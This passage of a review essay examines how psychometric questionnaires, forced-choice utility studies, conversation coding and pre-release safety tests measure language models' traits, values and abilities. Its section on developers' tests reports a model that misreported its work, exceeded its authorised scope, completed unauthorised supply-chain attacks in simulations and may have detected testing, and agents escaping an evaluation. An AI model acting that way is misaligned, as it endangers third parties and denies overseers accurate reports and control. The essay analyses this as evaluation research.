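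- For morality, the models gave advice on dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work, and GPT-4o judged which values the advice supported.

Jung and colleagues left out one model that did not follow the instructions well enough. Among the other 16, the correlations between test scores and behaviour were weak or negative for all three tests. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism but praised a female candidate's "warm and generous spirit", the kind of language that can count against women in hiring. They suggest that blunt statements about women trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a letter does not.

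Model size may explain part of the negative correlation for racism. Among the Qwen 2.5 models, the measured gap between the recommendations rose steadily from 0.86 in the smallest model to 3.21 in the largest. Within model families, larger models also tended to have lower racism scores on the questionnaire. A larger model may have more information about which neighbourhoods are wealthy, which it needs to steer users by race, and may also be better at giving acceptable answers to a questionnaire. If so, the correlation would reflect differences in capability rather than show that the questionnaire measures racism in reverse.

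Another weakness of the sexism result is that the models' scores on the letters ranged only from 1.42 to 1.75, and many varied by close to 0.1 between runs. This makes their ranking uncertain and a strong correlation with anything unlikely. Jung and colleagues also acknowledge that they used only one task for each attribute. Even so, their results give a developer no reason to treat a low sexism or racism score as a sign of unbiased behaviour.

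Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap for personality in *The Personality Illusion*. Self-reported traits were stable but did not consistently predict how the models behaved in five tasks. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) then asked in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* whether the questionnaires had been too general. Even in people, the correlation between a Big Five trait and a particular action rarely exceeds 0.20, while answers to questions about the intention to perform that action correlate with it at about 0.47.

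A general item in the new study was "I see myself as someone who is cautious", while a specific one asked whether the model intended to flip cards carefully in a particular game. Eleven models answered such items and completed four tasks, under about 54 combinations of settings and instructions. Sometimes the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, and sometimes they were in separate ones. These are the correlations between the specific items and behaviour:

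| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its own confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Going along with others' opinions | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Taking risks in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Stereotyped word associations | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The Big Five items predicted almost nothing in either arrangement, with correlations of at most about 0.07 in the expected direction.

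When asked about going along with others, the models described their intentions similarly in both arrangements, with a correlation of 0.59, but their behaviour in one was unrelated to their behaviour in the other. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire influenced the behaviour when both were in the same conversation. Asking a model about its intentions just before a safety test could therefore change the result.

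In the stereotyping task, models gave more stereotyped responses in conditions where they expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias. Kocielnik and colleagues consider this consistent with psychological theory, because people who try to suppress a bias can show the same pattern. But the theory is easier to confirm if a positive correlation counts as success in three tasks and a negative one counts as success in the fourth. Someone who took the models' stated intentions at face value would still wrongly expect less stereotyping in those conditions.

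Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B had clearly positive overall correlations across separate conversations. Giving the models characters to play made their self-reports more stable but did not generally make their behaviour match those reports. For honesty, the correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.38. A company that gives its chatbot a cautious personality should check whether the chatbot acts cautiously, even if it consistently describes itself that way.

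Prama and colleagues compare language models' self-ratings with their known failures. The models rate themselves as precise, kind and obedient, but they also invent facts, flatter users and sometimes disregard instructions when acting on their own. This shows that the self-ratings are too favourable. To find out whether they are also uninformative, researchers would have to check whether models that rate themselves as more precise invent fewer facts.

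### What counts as the respondent

In a study of people, each person is one respondent. With language models, researchers have to choose, and the studies in this section chose differently:

| Study | One respondent is | Scores compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | one run of a model | scales in the same questionnaire | mostly as expected |
| Serapio-García and colleagues | a prompted character | other questionnaires and written posts | good for larger, instruction-trained models |
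| *MindShift* | a model with an added description | the direction of the description | as expected in large models |
| Jung and colleagues | a model | other questionnaires | as expected |
| Jung and colleagues | a model | behaviour | weak or negative |
| Kocielnik and colleagues | a model under one set of conditions | behaviour | depends on the items, task and conversation |

The choice affects reliability, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences between respondents. Suppose an inventory has an error variance of 4. Among characters designed to be very different, the true scores might have a variance of 36, which gives a reliability of 36/40, or 0.90. Among repeated runs of one model without a character, the true variance might be only 1, which gives a reliability of 1/5, or 0.20. The error variance is the same in both cases, but the scores reliably distinguish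 only the characters, not the runs.

The correlation between test scores and behaviour can even have opposite signs within and between models. Suppose model A scores 1, 2 and 3 on a sexism test under three prompts, and its behaviour under those prompts is rated 6, 7 and 8 for sexism. Model B scores 4, 5 and 6 on the test and 3, 4 and 5 for behaviour. Within each model, a higher test score goes with more sexist behaviour. But model A has the lower average on the test and the higher average for behaviour, so the relationship is reversed between the models. The test would help someone choose a prompt for either model but mislead someone choosing between the models.

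Jung and colleagues studied differences between models, while Kocielnik and colleagues studied differences within each model, so their results could differ without contradicting each other. Jung and colleagues left out Cronbach's alpha and factor analysis because these methods need a proper sample of individuals, and nobody has established what a proper sample of language models would be. Using characters provides a large sample, but the results may depend on which characters the researchers invent.

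Ye and colleagues avoid part of the problem by defining a model's trait as a systematic pattern in its responses, without assuming a psychological state behind it. Under this definition, both a model and a character it is prompted to play can have measurable traits, but a score for one cannot be used as a score for the other.

Most of the apparent conflict between the favourable and unfavourable studies comes from these different comparisons. Li and colleagues call one of their results predictive validity, but they predicted answers about buying again from other answers, about usefulness and ease of use. The answers about usefulness and ease of use explained 44% of the variance in the answers about buying again for GPT-4o and 60% for people. Usefulness mattered more than ease of use to buying intentions in all four models, while the reverse was true for people. None of this conflicts with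 Jung and colleagues' finding that answers failed to predict behaviour.

Serapio-García and colleagues went beyond questionnaires when they examined social media posts that the models wrote. But the same character description shaped both the questionnaire answers and the posts, so the agreement between them does not show that a questionnaire can predict what a model will write without such a description.

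Studies disagree more substantially about what the answers of capable models reflect. Serapio-García and colleagues found evidence of real measurement in larger models, while *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* attributes most of the apparent consistency to response bias and does not limit this to small models. A fair comparison would give the same large models a balanced inventory with and without a character to play, and score the ordinary and reverse-keyed items separately. If the two scores agreed only when the model was playing a character, the inventory would be measuring the character.

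## Measuring values and dispositions from choices and conversations

Language models often do not behave the way they describe themselves in questionnaires. Some researchers therefore study the choices a model makes between outcomes, the text it writes, or the actions it takes during a task. Deciding what this evidence reveals about the model is often harder than adding up questionnaire ratings.

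### Choosing between two outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes, labeled A and B, and made them choose one in answer to "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. The researchers used the choices to estimate each outcome's utility, a number for how much the model prefers it.

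A model does not always make the same choice when asked again. Mazeika and colleagues therefore assume that the utility of an outcome varies from one question to the next along a bell curve, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If the utilities of two outcomes, $x$ and $y$, vary independently, the gap between them also follows a bell curve. Its mean is the difference between the two means, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. The model chooses $x$ whenever the gap is above zero. To find how often that happens, we divide the mean of the gap by its standard deviation:

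$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The probability of choosing $x$ is $\Phi(z)$, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

Suppose the fall in poverty has a mean utility of 1.5 and the kayak 0.5, and each has a variance of 0.5. Then $z$ is 1 and $\Phi(1)$ is 0.84, so the model should choose the fall in poverty 84 times out of 100. If each variance were 2, the same means would give $\Phi(0.5)$, or 0.69, so the model's choices would be less consistent.

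As in item response theory, a computer searches for the parameters that best reproduce the answers. Here the parameters are the means and variances. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) simplifies the search by giving every outcome the same variance.

Researchers can ask about every pair in a short list. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) asked about all 10,296 pairs of its 144 scenarios, ten times each. Mazeika's 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so the software selected only some, favouring outcomes it had seldom compared and whose utilities seemed close.

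The fit also tests whether the choices are coherent. Suppose the model prefers the kayak to ten dollars 84% of the time, again with variances of 0.5. The ten dollars then has a mean utility of −0.5, and the model should prefer the fall in poverty to it 98% of the time. If the model usually chose the ten dollars, its preferences would form a cycle, and no set of utilities could fit them. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen trios formed such a cycle. The fitted utilities also predicted choices better for larger models than for smaller ones.

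Forced choices reveal trade-offs that a rating scale can miss. A model can strongly agree that American and Japanese lives both matter, but it cannot choose both when a question makes it pick one. From many such choices, Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They note that the same model may deny preferring one country's people when asked directly.

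That ratio needs care, because it depends on how strongly the model responds to numbers. The researchers fitted a curve to the utility of saving $N$ lives in each country:

$$U(N) = a\ln N + b$$

Suppose $a$ is 1 for two countries, while $b$ is 0 for the first and 2.3 for the second. One life in the second country then has the same utility as ten in the first, since $\ln 10$ is 2.3. If $a$ were 0.5 for both, it would take about 100 lives in the first country to equal one in the second. A model whose choices depend little on the number of lives can therefore appear to value lives in the two countries very unequally, even if its preference between the countries is modest.

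Some models favour an option because of its position, so the researchers also asked each question in both orders and combined the answers. A model that always picked A would therefore look indifferent between the two options. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities remained highly correlated when the researchers changed the question's language, its wording or the option labels, or put a long software log before it.

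A more basic weakness is that the choices are artificial. The model cannot ask for details or decline both outcomes, and its answer has no consequences. Mazeika and colleagues call what they measured mainly stated preferences, which makes the method closer to a questionnaire than the word "choice" suggests.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared such answers with decisions in games. The researchers fitted preferences to the answers and used them to predict play in the final round, when a player no longer has to plan ahead. The most consistent mismatch concerned the model's own monetary payoff. The mismatch for the partner's payoff and the effect on the environment depended on the game and the model.

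### Scoring what a model writes

Free-text questions have no fixed options, so the model's response can mention anything, and the prompt may not reveal which attribute the researcher is studying. Mazeika and colleagues used open questions such as which painting in a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But this is still a question about preferences, so the result mostly shows that open and fixed-choice questions produce similar answers.

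Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for models' preferences in writing about other topics. They first fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The utilities covered policies and outcomes in which people of different religions or countries, or different animals, were saved. They correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

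The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. Every model wrote two versions of a text, one for an outcome it had ranked high and one for an outcome it had ranked low. Three other language models judged which version was better without seeing the outcomes. If the models cared about the outcomes they had ranked high, they should have written better texts for those outcomes.

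The researchers also varied the prompts in other ways, to check that the judges could detect a change in quality:

| Comparison | How often the first text won, without ties (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% (48.7 to 53.6) |
| Urging to do well against no urging | 76.8% (71.8 to 81.8) |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% (57.1 to 65.7) |
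| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% (35.7 to 45.3) |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference to the quality of the writing in 8,400 pairs of texts. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people did not produce better writing than a prompt with nothing at stake. Simply urging the models to write better did improve their writing, so they were capable of it.

The judges tended to favour longer texts, and urging added about 17 words to an essay and 66 to an incident report. This weakens the claim that urging made the writing much better, but it is not evidence that the preferences affected the writing. When Zhou and Ackerman compared features such as length, vocabulary and depth of argument, none differed reliably between the texts for preferred and dispreferred outcomes.

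The experiment tests only whether a preference makes a model try harder. A preference could instead affect what the model recommends. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A fitted utility may therefore help predict a model's advice but not its effort.

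Researchers can also score a text for the values it supports. Jung and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4o to score their models' advice on moral dilemmas. This method can capture considerations that no questionnaire item mentions, but the results depend on the scorer. If a model advises someone to stay near an ageing parent, one scorer may record loyalty and another may record care.

*Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence* (Villarreal-Zegarra, Paredes-Gonzales and García-Serna, 2026) is mainly about assessing people, but its standard for "algorithmic scores", meaning a language model's ratings of a text, is useful here too. Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues would want evidence that these scores agree with experts' ratings, remain stable when the prompt changes, and relate to something outside the text before treating them as a psychometric measure. Agreement between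 GPT-4o and a human reader about which value a piece of advice expresses would be only a first step toward meeting this standard.

### Values in real conversations

Researchers who set the task also decide which values can appear. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, avoided this by using real requests. They randomly sampled 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer required judgment instead of mainly facts.

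"Values in the Wild" defined a value as a consideration about what is good or important that guides a response. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each conversation and listed the values stated or implied in the assistant's replies. If a user complained that her job did not suit her, for example, advice to reshape the role would count as "personal agency", while advice to use it to learn new skills would count as "professional growth". Human reviewers judged that the extracted values accurately represented the conversations 98.8% of the time.

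The result was a list of 3,307 values. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, "professionalism" in 22.9% and "transparency" in 17.4%, while three-quarters of the values each made up less than 0.04% of the total. Many values depended on the task; for example, "healthy boundaries" came up unusually often in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events.

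The values Claude expressed also varied with the user's values. When Claude supported what a user valued, it expressed the same value in 20.1% of cases. When it strongly resisted, which happened in 3.0% of conversations, the figure was 1.2%. Users who expressed "deception", mostly while trying to get harmful or explicit content, tended to receive replies about honesty and preventing harm. A questionnaire that gives a model one honesty score cannot show when the model's answers emphasize honesty.

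The method is much less reliable for counting rare values. Values such as "dominance" and "amorality" mostly appeared in about 0.01% of conversations, or roughly 30. If the coding model wrongly assigned such a label in 0.1% of conversations, it would produce about 300 false cases. Huang and colleagues used the rare labels more sensibly, as leads to possible jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's restrictions).

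Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, made the list easier to use. The researchers grouped the 3,307 values into 339 and had Claude mark each as present or absent in 309,815 new conversations. The sample covered three models and 20 languages equally, with about 5,000 conversations for each combination. They then looked for values that tended to occur together and found four main axes:

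- deference or caution
- warmth or rigour
- depth or brevity
- candour or execution, which means delivering a polished, confident result

After controlling for the task, the topic and the user's values, Opus 4.7's average position was 0.24 standard deviations towards caution and Sonnet 4.6's was 0.14 towards deference, a gap of 0.38. If the positions of both models' conversations follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, a randomly chosen Opus conversation would be more cautious than a randomly chosen Sonnet conversation about 61% of the time. The difference is detectable in a large sample but too small to identify the model reliably from a single conversation.

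Claude's replies also varied by language, and were warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of its quality. The researchers do not know whether the differences between languages reflect the training data, different conversational customs or both.

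According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the four axes capture about 15% of the variation that remains after the controls, and the two ends of an axis are not always true opposites. A reply could express both depth and brevity, for example.

Both studies used Claude to label Claude's own conversations. Huang and colleagues note that Claude may be inclined to find helpfulness because its training emphasises it. For the 2026 study, The Decoder reports that Anthropic checked labels by hand and translated 800 conversations into eight languages to look for bias, but could not rule it out. The profiles matched the impressions of users and Anthropic's staff, but Anthropic made that comparison itself. Having another company's model label the conversations as well would be a better check.

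The samples also leave out factual requests and include only people who chose to use Claude, who may differ from users of other assistants. People choose between Claude's models too, so users of different models may differ, and the controls can remove only the differences that the coding model detected. Controlling for the user's values may remove part of the model's influence, since a user can adopt a value after reading Claude's reply. The coding in the 2025 study did not record who expressed a value first.

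Outsiders cannot easily repeat the work, because the conversations are private. The method also works only on models that people already use, so it cannot help a developer decide whether to release a new one.

### Developers' tests before release

Before releasing a model, developers test it for undesirable dispositions, such as deceiving users or exceeding its authority. These tests are behavioural evaluations, not psychometric inventories. The tester gives the model a task and limits on what it may do, then checks its actions and its account of them. The result is usually how often the model broke a rule, not a trait score compared with a norm group. Ye and colleagues exclude evaluations that do not use psychometric methods or principles from their review, which would leave out many tests of this kind.

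Such tests influenced OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests, the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. It sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and reporting its work.

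According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain said that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. The *Wall Street Journal*, which broke the story, did not name the evaluations. Without the tests and scores, outsiders cannot judge how large the decline was or whether it would replicate. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI took the results seriously, but much weaker evidence that the measurements were good.

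The UK's AI Security Institute tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity tasks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 completed none, in a smaller set of tests. A supply-chain attack inserts malicious code into software that other people rely on. Astra sometimes continued even after the instructions said that anything not listed was out of scope. In some runs it reasoned that an action was outside the permitted scope and then took it anyway.

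A questionnaire could not produce this evidence. It can record a model's claim that it respects limits, sincere or not, but here the model had a reason and the means to cross them.

The percentages still mix disposition with ability, because a model has to be both willing to attempt an attack and able to complete it. Suppose both models had attempted an attack in 30% of runs. If Sol had succeeded in 21% of its attempts and Astra in about 97%, the results would be 6.3% and 29.2%, even though the models were equally willing. Counting attempts separately from successes would show how much of the gap comes from willingness and how much from ability.

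Developers face a related problem when they try to correct the behaviour. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at avoiding "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. A model that stops at the first obstacle will seldom exceed its authority, so training it to persist may make it both more useful and more likely to overstep. Jain described the balance as difficult.

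A model may also detect that it is being tested, and might then behave better than usual to pass, or worse on the assumption that nobody can get hurt. The institute acknowledged that awareness of the simulation could have influenced Astra, whose stated reasons for going ahead included a belief that an action was harmless. The institute still counted the actions as failures to follow instructions. It ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, so the percentages do not estimate how often the released product would attack anyone.

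Simulation cannot fully explain such behaviour, because OpenAI's agents had already escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation that summer and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers.

A model that breaks no rules in 100 independent runs could still have a true violation rate as high as about 3%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. At that rate, an agent could commit up to 30,000 violations in a million similar tasks. More runs without a violation would lower the limit, but only for situations like those in the test.

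## How trait assessment differs from ability testing in purpose and method

A count of completed attacks reflects both ability and disposition, but researchers usually measure the two with different tests. These tests differ in more than their subject:

| | Ability testing | Trait assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | What can the system do at its best? | What does it usually do, prefer or express? |
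| Kind of item | A problem to solve | A statement to rate or a preference to state |
| Basis of scoring | A key of correct answers, sometimes with a time limit | A rule that assigns each answer to a trait |
| Meaning of a higher score | Better performance | More of the trait, welcome or not |
| Norm group | Helps to compare test takers | Needed to call a score high or low |
| Typical source of false results | Leaked items, mistakes in the key | Agreement bias, desirable answers, the prompt |
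| Use of the result | Ranking models, following progress, finding dangerous skills | Describing or adjusting a model's character, looking for bias |

Ability testing aims to measure a system's best performance, so testers may look for prompts that improve it. Ye and colleagues note that asking a model to reason step by step can improve its answers, and that asking it to play a role can change the personality and values it expresses. Ability testers can try several prompts and keep the highest score, as long as they do the same for other models. Trait assessment has no best result, so testers have to choose a prompt for some other reason, such as that customers will use the model with the same instructions.

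Ability tests and trait assessments can use similar items, such as one about a colleague who has missed a deadline for the third time. Respondents try to identify the most effective response in an ability test, but report what they would usually do in a trait assessment.

The scoring rules of a personality inventory assign each answer to a trait rather than marking it correct or incorrect. An ability test has a key of correct answers, and testers can find mistakes in that key because strong test takers should do better than weak ones on every item. *Position* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an item from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test for computers, that asked why demand for rentals had fallen. Weaker systems were more likely to be marked correct on it because the test's annotations contained an error.

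We know roughly what a model did when it solved 38 of 39 balance-scale problems, even if nobody else has tried them, but an extraversion score of 3.7 out of 5 means little until we know what others score. Norms also help with ability scores, but the reader has to know which population they come from. Zhuang and colleagues explain that in item response theory, an ability of 1.6 usually means 1.6 standard deviations above the average of the population used to calibrate the items. The same model would score higher if the items had been calibrated on a weaker population.

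A change in a model's answers can be an error on an ability test but a correct result on a personality inventory. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) examines how a model's memory of its user alters its emotional reasoning, using tests whose correct answers should not vary with the user's persona. If the model's answers do vary, at least some of them are wrong. On a personality inventory, a model that plays first a shy character and then an outgoing one should change its answers. A model may also have memorised the key to an ability test. A personality inventory has no correct answers to memorise, so at most the model may have learned which answers look admirable.

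### What an answer key adds

Suppose a model either knows the answers to a set of five-option questions or guesses at random, and we consider both equally likely. A model that knows the answers is always correct, while one that guesses is correct one time in five. A single correct answer therefore makes knowledge five times as likely as guessing, and five in a row make it $5^5$, or 3,125, times as likely. This calculation requires no other observations of the model, and it holds whether or not the model finds the answers the way a person would.

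Zhuang and colleagues use a version of item response theory that allows for guessing. It adds a guessing factor $c$ to the two-parameter model:

$$P = c + (1-c)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

With $c = 0.2$, a test taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6, instead of 0.5. The guessing factor $c$ can be higher if the question gives the answer away. One medical item lists the hallmark features of anorexia nervosa so plainly that common sense is almost enough to answer it. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of medical knowledge.

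Suppose a model gives itself 5 out of 5 for "is talkative". To weigh this evidence, we need to know how often talkative models give themselves a 5 and how often quiet ones do. If the figures are 60% and 20%, the rating triples the odds that the model is talkative. If both are 60%, the rating leaves the odds unchanged. The inventory cannot supply these figures, so someone has to observe models in conversation to get them. A trait rating therefore gets its meaning entirely from its links with other behaviour, whereas a correct answer on an ability test is already evidence of some capacity, even if only the capacity to recall a leaked answer.

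### Do ability scores need the same links?

Ability scores arguably need to be linked to behaviour too, since few people care about multiple-choice questions for their own sake. GPT-4o answered 85.7% of the questions on MedQA, a medical test, correctly. Zhuang and colleagues raise two questions that can't be resolved with the answer key: whether this score makes the model ready to serve real patients, and whether its wrong answers reflect its limitations, momentary lapses or bad questions.

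Research on emotional intelligence, the ability to recognise, understand and manage emotions, provides good evidence for this reply. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in Chinese and English. Some questions, such as which emotion a character feels or how serious a crisis is, had correct answers. The models also responded to people in distress, and the researchers ranked these responses by comparing them in pairs.

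GPT-5 had the second-best accuracy on the keyed questions in both languages, but its conversations ranked last in Chinese and second to last in English. Kimi K2 had below-average accuracy on the keyed questions, but its conversations ranked second in Chinese and first in English. Excluding ties, GPT-5 won only 1.43% of its English comparisons with Kimi K2. Across all nine models, average accuracy and average conversation rating correlate at about −0.25 in Chinese and −0.1 in English. Nine models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but these results give no reason to choose a companion chatbot by its accuracy on such questions.

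One user said she had prepared a candlelit anniversary dinner, but her husband came home late without a gift. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then offered communication strategies and a menu of options. Doubao, the top model in Chinese conversation, expressed the hurt she had only implied. Lv and colleagues interpret such results as a split between understanding emotions and interacting well. But GPT-5 may be able to write the warmer reply and just usually give advice instead. If so, the conversations measured its typical performance, while the keyed questions measured its maximum performance. Asking GPT-5 to offer sympathy without advice would help distinguish the two explanations.

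The reply therefore holds for any claim that goes beyond the test questions, as most interesting claims do. But even if MedQA scores were unrelated to treating patients, they would still show that GPT-4o had answered most of a set of hard medical questions correctly, whereas extraversion ratings unrelated to how models converse would only record the numbers the models had picked.

Much of this difference comes from self-report rather than from traits themselves. Solving a sum requires a person to do arithmetic, whereas a questionnaire item about talkativeness only asks them to describe how they behave. When testers count how often a model exceeds its authority, they observe the disposition directly, so the count is meaningful even without evidence linking it to other behaviour. Like an exam score, it still needs further evidence before anyone applies it outside the test.

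### Why researchers tested ability first

Pellert and colleagues connect the early focus on cognitive tests with AI's general interest in planning and problem-solving. This explanation is the best documented because Evans, and later Bringsjord and Schimanski, stated their aims in their own papers, and a personality inventory would not have helped them achieve those aims. It does not apply to the psychologists who simulated personality, whose documented aim was to explain people.

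Pellert and colleagues also mention that psychometrics began with measuring intelligence. That is true but explains little about the 1960s. By then the field had long since moved beyond intelligence, as the Educational Testing Service's part in the 1962 conference on personality shows.

Early programs could not have read a questionnaire, since ANALOGY could not even process a drawing. However, the idea that this stopped anyone from assessing personality is only an inference. A programmer could have entered an inventory by hand, although the program's answers would have shown little except what the programmer had put in. Psychiatrists could also rate PARRY's replies without giving it a questionnaire. The limits of early programs therefore explain the lack of questionnaires much better than the lack of personality assessments.

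The idea that researchers preferred items with correct answers because they were easier to work with is conjecture. Jones's warning in 1963 that modellers were tempted to judge programs by their success makes it plausible, but Evans gave other reasons for choosing his test. Researchers have stated the preference explicitly in more recent work. *EmoBench* (2024) calls self-report unsuitable for language models and favours tests of emotional ability. This makes the conjecture more believable, but it doesn't establish what researchers were thinking sixty years earlier.

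Colby, Loehlin and Simon all combined computer models with psychology, so a division of labour between computer scientists building programs and psychologists studying personality poorly explains the early focus on ability. The two kinds of work differed more clearly in purpose than in who did them. A split between the disciplines may have mattered more in later decades, but this explanation is also conjecture. Ye and colleagues complain that researchers studying language models still often work in isolation on single attributes, but they do not offer this as an explanation for the earlier focus.

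### Emotional intelligence as an ability

Psychologists measure emotional intelligence both as a trait and as an ability. People usually describe themselves in trait measures and answer questions about emotional situations in ability measures. *Emotional Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2023) prefers questions about understanding because models have no emotional states of their own. Several studies had already tested language models' emotional intelligence by March 2026, when Li and colleagues wrote that evaluations largely overlook it.

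Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five ability tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3. Each model took every test ten times, in separate conversations, in December 2024 and January 2025. The researchers compared the results with published scores from the people on whom psychologists had first validated the tests:

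| Test | Task | Models (% of points) | People (% of points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | Choose the most effective action for someone in a bad situation | 78 | 52 |
| STEU | Infer an emotion or its cause from a short scene | 78 | 60 |
| GEMOK-Blends | Pick the pair of emotions in a longer description | 85 | 67 |
| GECo Regulation | Choose helpful thoughts about one's own situation | 86 | 56 |
| GECo Management | Respond to someone else's emotion at work | 75 | 45 |
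| Average | | 81 | 56 |

The human samples were mostly students, along with some university staff and, for GEMOK-Blends, 180 online workers. The statistical comparisons treated 60 runs of six models as 60 separate respondents, which exaggerates their precision, but every model scored well above the human average. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) mentions earlier tests with results less favourable to models, which found substantial gaps between models and people.

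The answer keys for these five tests are less authoritative than an arithmetic key. Experts chose the best actions in the STEM, and most of the other keys are based on theories of emotion and conflict. A high score therefore partly reflects agreement with psychologists, whose books and papers may be in a model's training data. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) describes a study by Dalal and colleagues in which people rated a model's incorrect STEU answers and found some of them reasonable.

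One GECo item combines the wording of a trait measure with the scoring of an ability test. The test taker has finished an important project, but the boss complains about neglected work. The question is, "What do you think?" Recalling the client's praise counts as a helpful thought, but deciding that the boss is always unfair does not. A person who would resent the boss can still get full marks by recognising the healthier thoughts. A model can do the same without having any irritation to control. The score is therefore good evidence of knowledge about emotions but much weaker evidence of how anyone behaves when upset.

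Test takers can find the full STEM and STEU online, so the models may have seen the questions in training. Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests, which 467 people took along with the originals. People scored 62% on the original tests and 63% on the new ones, and the researchers concluded that the two sets were equally difficult. But large differences between individual tests cancelled out in this average, since the new STEM was much easier than the original (93% against 69%) and the new GEMOK-Blends was much harder (47% against 68%). ChatGPT-4 could write plausible questions, but researchers still had to test them on people to find out how hard they were.

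In *Heartificial Intelligence*, Williams and Rosman (2025) used both ability and trait measures on the same eleven models. GPT-4o scored 80% on the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding, compared with 71% for psychology students. On the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, which asks respondents about their own emotional reactions, it scored 14, compared with an average of 44.6 for female psychology students. Williams and Rosman conclude that GPT-4o "performed significantly worse" than the students on this questionnaire.

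That wording treats a trait score as if it were an ability score. If GPT-4o has no feelings, as Williams and Rosman believe, a low rating is accurate and a score of 44 would have been misleading. Five of the other models scored exactly 0, which may mean they denied having feelings or failed to give usable ratings. None of these results shows how a model would treat an upset user.

### Theory of mind, creativity and morality

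Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. Its tests usually have clear answers, because the story specifies what each character has seen and said. Williams and Rosman used stories about misunderstandings, double bluffs, white lies and persuasion, and three models got perfect scores on all four kinds. But the human comparison groups were children, and the best-performing group was eight-year-olds, so the result does not show that the models understand such stories better than adults do.

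Good results can also be fragile. Pellert and colleagues report that the results behind an early claim of childlike theory of mind in models disappeared after small changes to the problems that left the underlying principle intact. Even a robust result would not be evidence of kindness, since con artists also need to know what their victims believe.

Creativity tests rarely have one correct answer. Bringsjord and Schimanski's tin-can task is still an ability test, because the test taker is supposed to try hard, but the scorer has to decide which lists of uses are better. The score depends on what other test takers wrote if she rewards rare ideas, or on the judges' taste if she uses judges. *Assessing and Understanding Creativity in Large Language Models* (2024) compares creative performance with results on the Big Five and an empathy questionnaire. This is a reasonable way to study how an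 ability relates to apparent traits, but creativity is still an ability in that comparison.

Situational judgment tests add another difficulty, because they score social choices against a standard that somebody has to set. Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024) report in *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* that models can do better than people on such a test. Whether this reflects social skill depends on whether the highest-scoring choices work better in practice.

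Moral questions are the hardest to classify. Ye and colleagues group morality with personality, but emotional and social skills with cognition. Some parts of moral reasoning do have correct answers, such as whether a conclusion follows from a stated principle or whether someone has overlooked a relevant fact. A test could score these parts and still accept opposite verdicts on the same dilemma. But a test that gives a point for agreeing with most people that a worker should report a colleague's theft would measure agreement with the majority, even though it has an answer key. A model that argues carefully for a private warning would lose the point, and one that copies the usual opinion would earn it.
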